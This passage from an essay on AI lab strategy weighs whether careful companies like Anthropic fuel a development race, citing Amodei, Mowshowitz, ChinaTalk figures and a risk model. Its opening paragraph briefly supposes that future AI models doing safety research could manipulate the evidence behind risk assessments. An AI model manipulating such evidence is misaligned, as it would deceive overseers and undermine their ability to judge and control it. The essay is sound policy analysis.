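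The company also has to notice that alignment is going badly. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would find this out in time. Anthropic warns in its own policy that future models may do much of the research behind its risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. If Anthropic did reach that conclusion, somebody would have to restrain AI agents, including Anthropic's own.

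### Do the companies create the need?

The more serious objection to the mainstream plans is that the companies following them help create the race they might need to slow down. When a careful company builds a stronger model, its rivals hurry to match it, investors put more money into the field, and everyone has less time for alignment. So even if a plan requires little restraint by itself, carrying it out may increase how much restraint the world needs.

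Amodei partly concedes this. His strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic encourages other companies to copy its careful practices by showing that they can succeed commercially. He writes that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore sets off two races, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate.

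ChinaTalk's figures suggest that Chinese laboratories would be about seven months further behind without American models and methods. If so, the leaders' work has roughly halved their own lead. A company that moves faster therefore also speeds up the rivals it wants to stay ahead of. This reduces L in the model above, so the company needs more restraint from others than its raw speed would suggest.

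It also changes the earlier example with five developers. If the company's presence makes everyone hurry, raising each developer's risk by a tenth, the total risk with all five in the race is 11 percentage points before counting the benefits of the company's research. Staying in the race is then better than pausing only if that research cuts everyone's risk by more than 27%, rather than 20%.

Anthropic can answer that the race would go on without it. OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies have their own reasons to build stronger agents, and without Anthropic, AI development might have been only slightly slower and considerably less careful. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators. Amodei also says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in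 it.

This is a reasonable defence of having a careful company near the front, but a weaker defence of being the leader, because Amodei notes that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. A company in second place could publish its safety research and recruit on its reputation while doing less to set the pace. However, it would have less influence over the leader, and Anthropic's investors presumably want it to lead.

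The alternatives can also contribute to the race, for instance if companies release more powerful agents because they trust a guardrail. But LawZero, with tens of millions of dollars, has much less effect on the pace than a company that trains the world's strongest models.

How much the companies need from one another also depends on how well alignment is going, and their leaders have become less confident about that. In February, Anthropic said the problem of careless rivals had not yet arisen. By September, Amodei believed developers had to slow down so that safety could keep up. According to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic now think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones.
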